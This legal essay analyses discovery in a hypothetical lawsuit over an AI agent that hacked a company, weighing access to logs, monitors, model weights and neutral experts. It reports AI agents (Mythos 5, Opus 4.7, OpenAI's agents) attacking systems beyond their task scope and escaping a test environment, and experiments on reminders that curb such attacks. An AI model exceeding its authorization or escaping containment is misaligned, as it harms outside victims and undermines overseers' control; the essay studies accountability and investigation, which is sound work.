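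Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars a plaintiff from proving negligence with safeguards the defendant added after the harm, but it allows them as evidence that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. The company might therefore get test results for the developer's new monitors in discovery and still be unable to use them at trial. If the developer conceded that it could have used effective monitoring, the company would have much less reason to ask for those results.

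The consequence of refusing should depend on whether the judge has ordered disclosure. If the developer disobeyed an order to let the expert test the safeguards, the judge could accept as proved that the safeguards would have stopped the agent. If the judge let the developer withhold the rules because they were dangerous, the judge could require it in return to give up the argument that no available safeguard would have worked.

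### The weights

The judge should refuse to give the company a copy of the weights, because resolving the disputed facts doesn't require it. The logs show what the agent did, and the reports and emails show what the developer knew. The company might want to use the model to help prove that a simple precaution would have prevented the attack, but an expert could test that on the developer's computers.

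Anthropic's experiments show how such tests could work. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 transcript at points close to harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

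Both sides in the hypothetical case could use a result like this. The company could argue that one sentence in the prompt might have prevented the damage. The developer could reply that the effect faded quickly, so an instruction at the start of a many-hour task might have made no difference. The company's expert would want to try other wordings, repeat the reminder at intervals and run the whole exercise from the beginning.

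The test might suit a case about Opus 4.7 better. Anthropic found that this model attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it lacked authorization. But an edited transcript and a simulated network can't fully reproduce the original events, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. An expert hired by the company should be able to read a sample of the responses directly.

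Access to the model's activations would add little at first. They might indicate whether the model's internal state reflected that its target was real, but Anthropic's internal studies of Mythos 5 gave only weak evidence on such questions. The judge could reconsider access if the developer relied on its own study of the activations.

The danger of releasing the weights would be unusually easy to show. The model has already broken into a real company while its safeguards were off, and someone who stole the weights could also run it without safeguards. Neither NSO nor Apple gave a court such direct evidence of what a leak might allow others to do.

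The developer must still preserve the model and let the expert use it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and closed it to researchers, so METR could not question it. That was a sensible precaution, but in a lawsuit it would prevent a fair test. The judge could order the developer to restart the model on an isolated computer for a limited time. If the developer refused, the judge could bar it from using its own reruns as evidence and accept as proved that a clear instruction would have prevented the attack.

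A stipulation could make even these tests unnecessary. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. If the hypothetical developer agreed that isolation would have prevented the attack, the company would not need to prove that a better prompt would also have prevented it. The parties could then focus on who was responsible for the connection, whether the attack was foreseeable and how much the company lost.

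### Ranking the forms of access

The list below runs roughly from least exposure to most. The ranking assumes the judge uses a neutral expert mainly to examine the monitoring rules.

| Form of access | What it could prove in this case | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulation | That isolating the network would have prevented the attack | Almost nothing |
| Documents | What the staff knew and decided | Confidential decisions and some unfixed flaws |
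| Agent logs | What the agent did, and the reasoning it wrote down | Attack methods and other victims' data |
| Neutral expert | Whether a safeguard would have stopped the agent | The rules, to one person who answers to the court |
| Supervised queries to the preserved version | Whether a different instruction would have changed the outcome | Dangerous answers and some details of the model's abilities |
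| Guarded inspection | How the test software, filters or activations worked | Methods that the reviewers could remember |
| Copy of the weights | Little more than supervised tests could | The entire model |

The company shouldn't have to exhaust each option before asking for the next. The logs and documents provide different information, so the judge could order both at the start. But the company should have to identify a remaining factual dispute before it can query the model or inspect the filters. This follows Ray's approach in the X case, though a dispute about how to prevent the attack would give this company a better reason to examine the model.

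A stipulation should come first only if it covers the whole dispute. A developer might agree that the network was misconfigured but argue that a sensible model would not have attacked anyone and that nobody could have predicted the attack. The company would still need the earlier reports and perhaps some tests. The judge should ask what each side could still argue after signing the stipulation.

A neutral expert's usefulness depends on the terms of the appointment. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack shows how a developer that sets those terms can limit an investigation. OpenAI gave the investigators valuable access, including over a thousand transcripts and interviews with nine researchers. But they had only six days on site, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes from the review. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from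 the published report.

METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An expert appointed under Rule 706 would answer to the judge and not need the developer's approval for the final report. The judge should also let that expert request records directly and return for more if the first set is incomplete.

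That flexibility mattered in METR's investigation. The team first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a later visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts selected by a broader search, including some from the first set. METR substantially revised its report after the additional visits.

Thorough testing is also expensive. METR used an estimated $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days. In the hypothetical case, Rule 26(c) would let the judge divide the cost between the parties. A right to test the model might be worth little to a small business that had to pay the full cost.

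### How much wider access could reasonably go

The best argument for wider access is that the developer controls nearly all the evidence about its own mistake. It chooses the logs, runs the tests and writes the first explanation, and any of these may be wrong. Running every experiment on the developer's machines would also give it the kind of control that the publishers complained OpenAI had over its sandbox.

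The company could add that the developer already let a testing firm use the model without safeguards, so it can hardly claim that no outsider could ever do so safely. Anthropic has gone further in its own case by agreeing to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information.

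According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July 2026 that independent researchers investigating serious incidents should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Although this isn't a rule of discovery, it is a useful comparison because METR wants to find the root cause, which usually takes more evidence than proving negligence. Even so, The Decoder mentions running the models but not taking a copy of their weights.

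It would therefore be hard to justify giving a litigant more than METR thinks a full investigation needs. The company might want to search the training data to show that the developer had rewarded reckless behavior. That would be reasonable if the company had pleaded a training defect and the logs or reports supported the claim. In a case about an open network connection, the burden of the search would probably far outweigh its benefit.

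The developer's best argument for refusing is that supervised access fails easily, as the same history shows. A specialist firm built the test environment, and an error there let the agent out. A law firm or a court's expert would probably have less experience, and another mistake could harm people outside the lawsuit.

This argument is convincing against handing out copies of the weights. It is much less convincing against tests on a computer with no network connection, because the open connection caused the earlier problem. The developer could reasonably ask for an engineer from each side to confirm the isolation before a test starts.

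### When danger becomes a shield

Calling a model dangerous could give developers an easy way to avoid embarrassing discovery. The more harmful a model's behavior was, the easier it would be to argue that nobody should examine it. A careless developer could then be in a better legal position than one whose model had done less damage.

A judge can guard against this by asking for evidence about each item. The developer should have a security engineer explain who could misuse the material, what they could do with it, and whether the proposed safeguards would stop them. It should also say which outsiders already have access. If a testing firm can use the model without its filters, the developer needs to explain why a court's expert can't under stricter conditions.

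The judge also has to distinguish danger from commercial secrecy. OpenAI limited METR's public report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. METR's private report to OpenAI had included more than 100. A company may have good reasons to protect its intellectual property, but an order restricting the material to outside lawyers and experts usually addresses that concern. A danger to the public may justify stricter limits.

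If a developer had to concede a fact whenever it withheld something, a plaintiff could demand the weights just to force a valuable concession, knowing that no responsible developer would release them. Ray noticed a similar tactic in X's request for OpenAI's code. A judge should require a concession only after the plaintiff has shown a real need for the material, and the concession should cover only what the material would help to prove.

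### When a developer would rather take the sanction

A rich developer might prefer to lose the case, as NSO may have done. If the hypothetical company's losses were small, the developer could compensate it and keep its weights and internal reports secret.

The same kind of sanction could still hurt an American developer more than it hurt NSO. Hamilton's formal finding mainly concerned jurisdiction, which a developer based in California could not dispute. A finding against such a developer would more likely establish that it was careless or caused the damage.

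If the company wants only compensation, the judge may have little reason to insist on disclosure after such a finding. Discovery exists to help decide the case, and a developer that accepts responsibility has settled most of the dispute. Other victims and the public would learn less about what happened, but a regulator or public investigation would be better suited to finding out. The company would still need the logs if the parties disagreed about the size of its losses.

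If the judge does need the evidence, contempt is a stronger tool than a finding of fact. The judge could impose daily fines that rise until the developer lets the expert in, so the developer could not buy secrecy with a single payment. WhatsApp's 2026 motion failed for lack of proof, but a judge could easily establish that a developer had refused to open an inspection room.

An injunction also requires more evidence than a payment does. LASST has asked the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. The law already forbids much of this, so OpenAI might not learn from the order what to change. A more useful order could require an independent check that a test network is offline before each hacking test. To write that order, the court would need to know how the agents got out, even if OpenAI had accepted liability.
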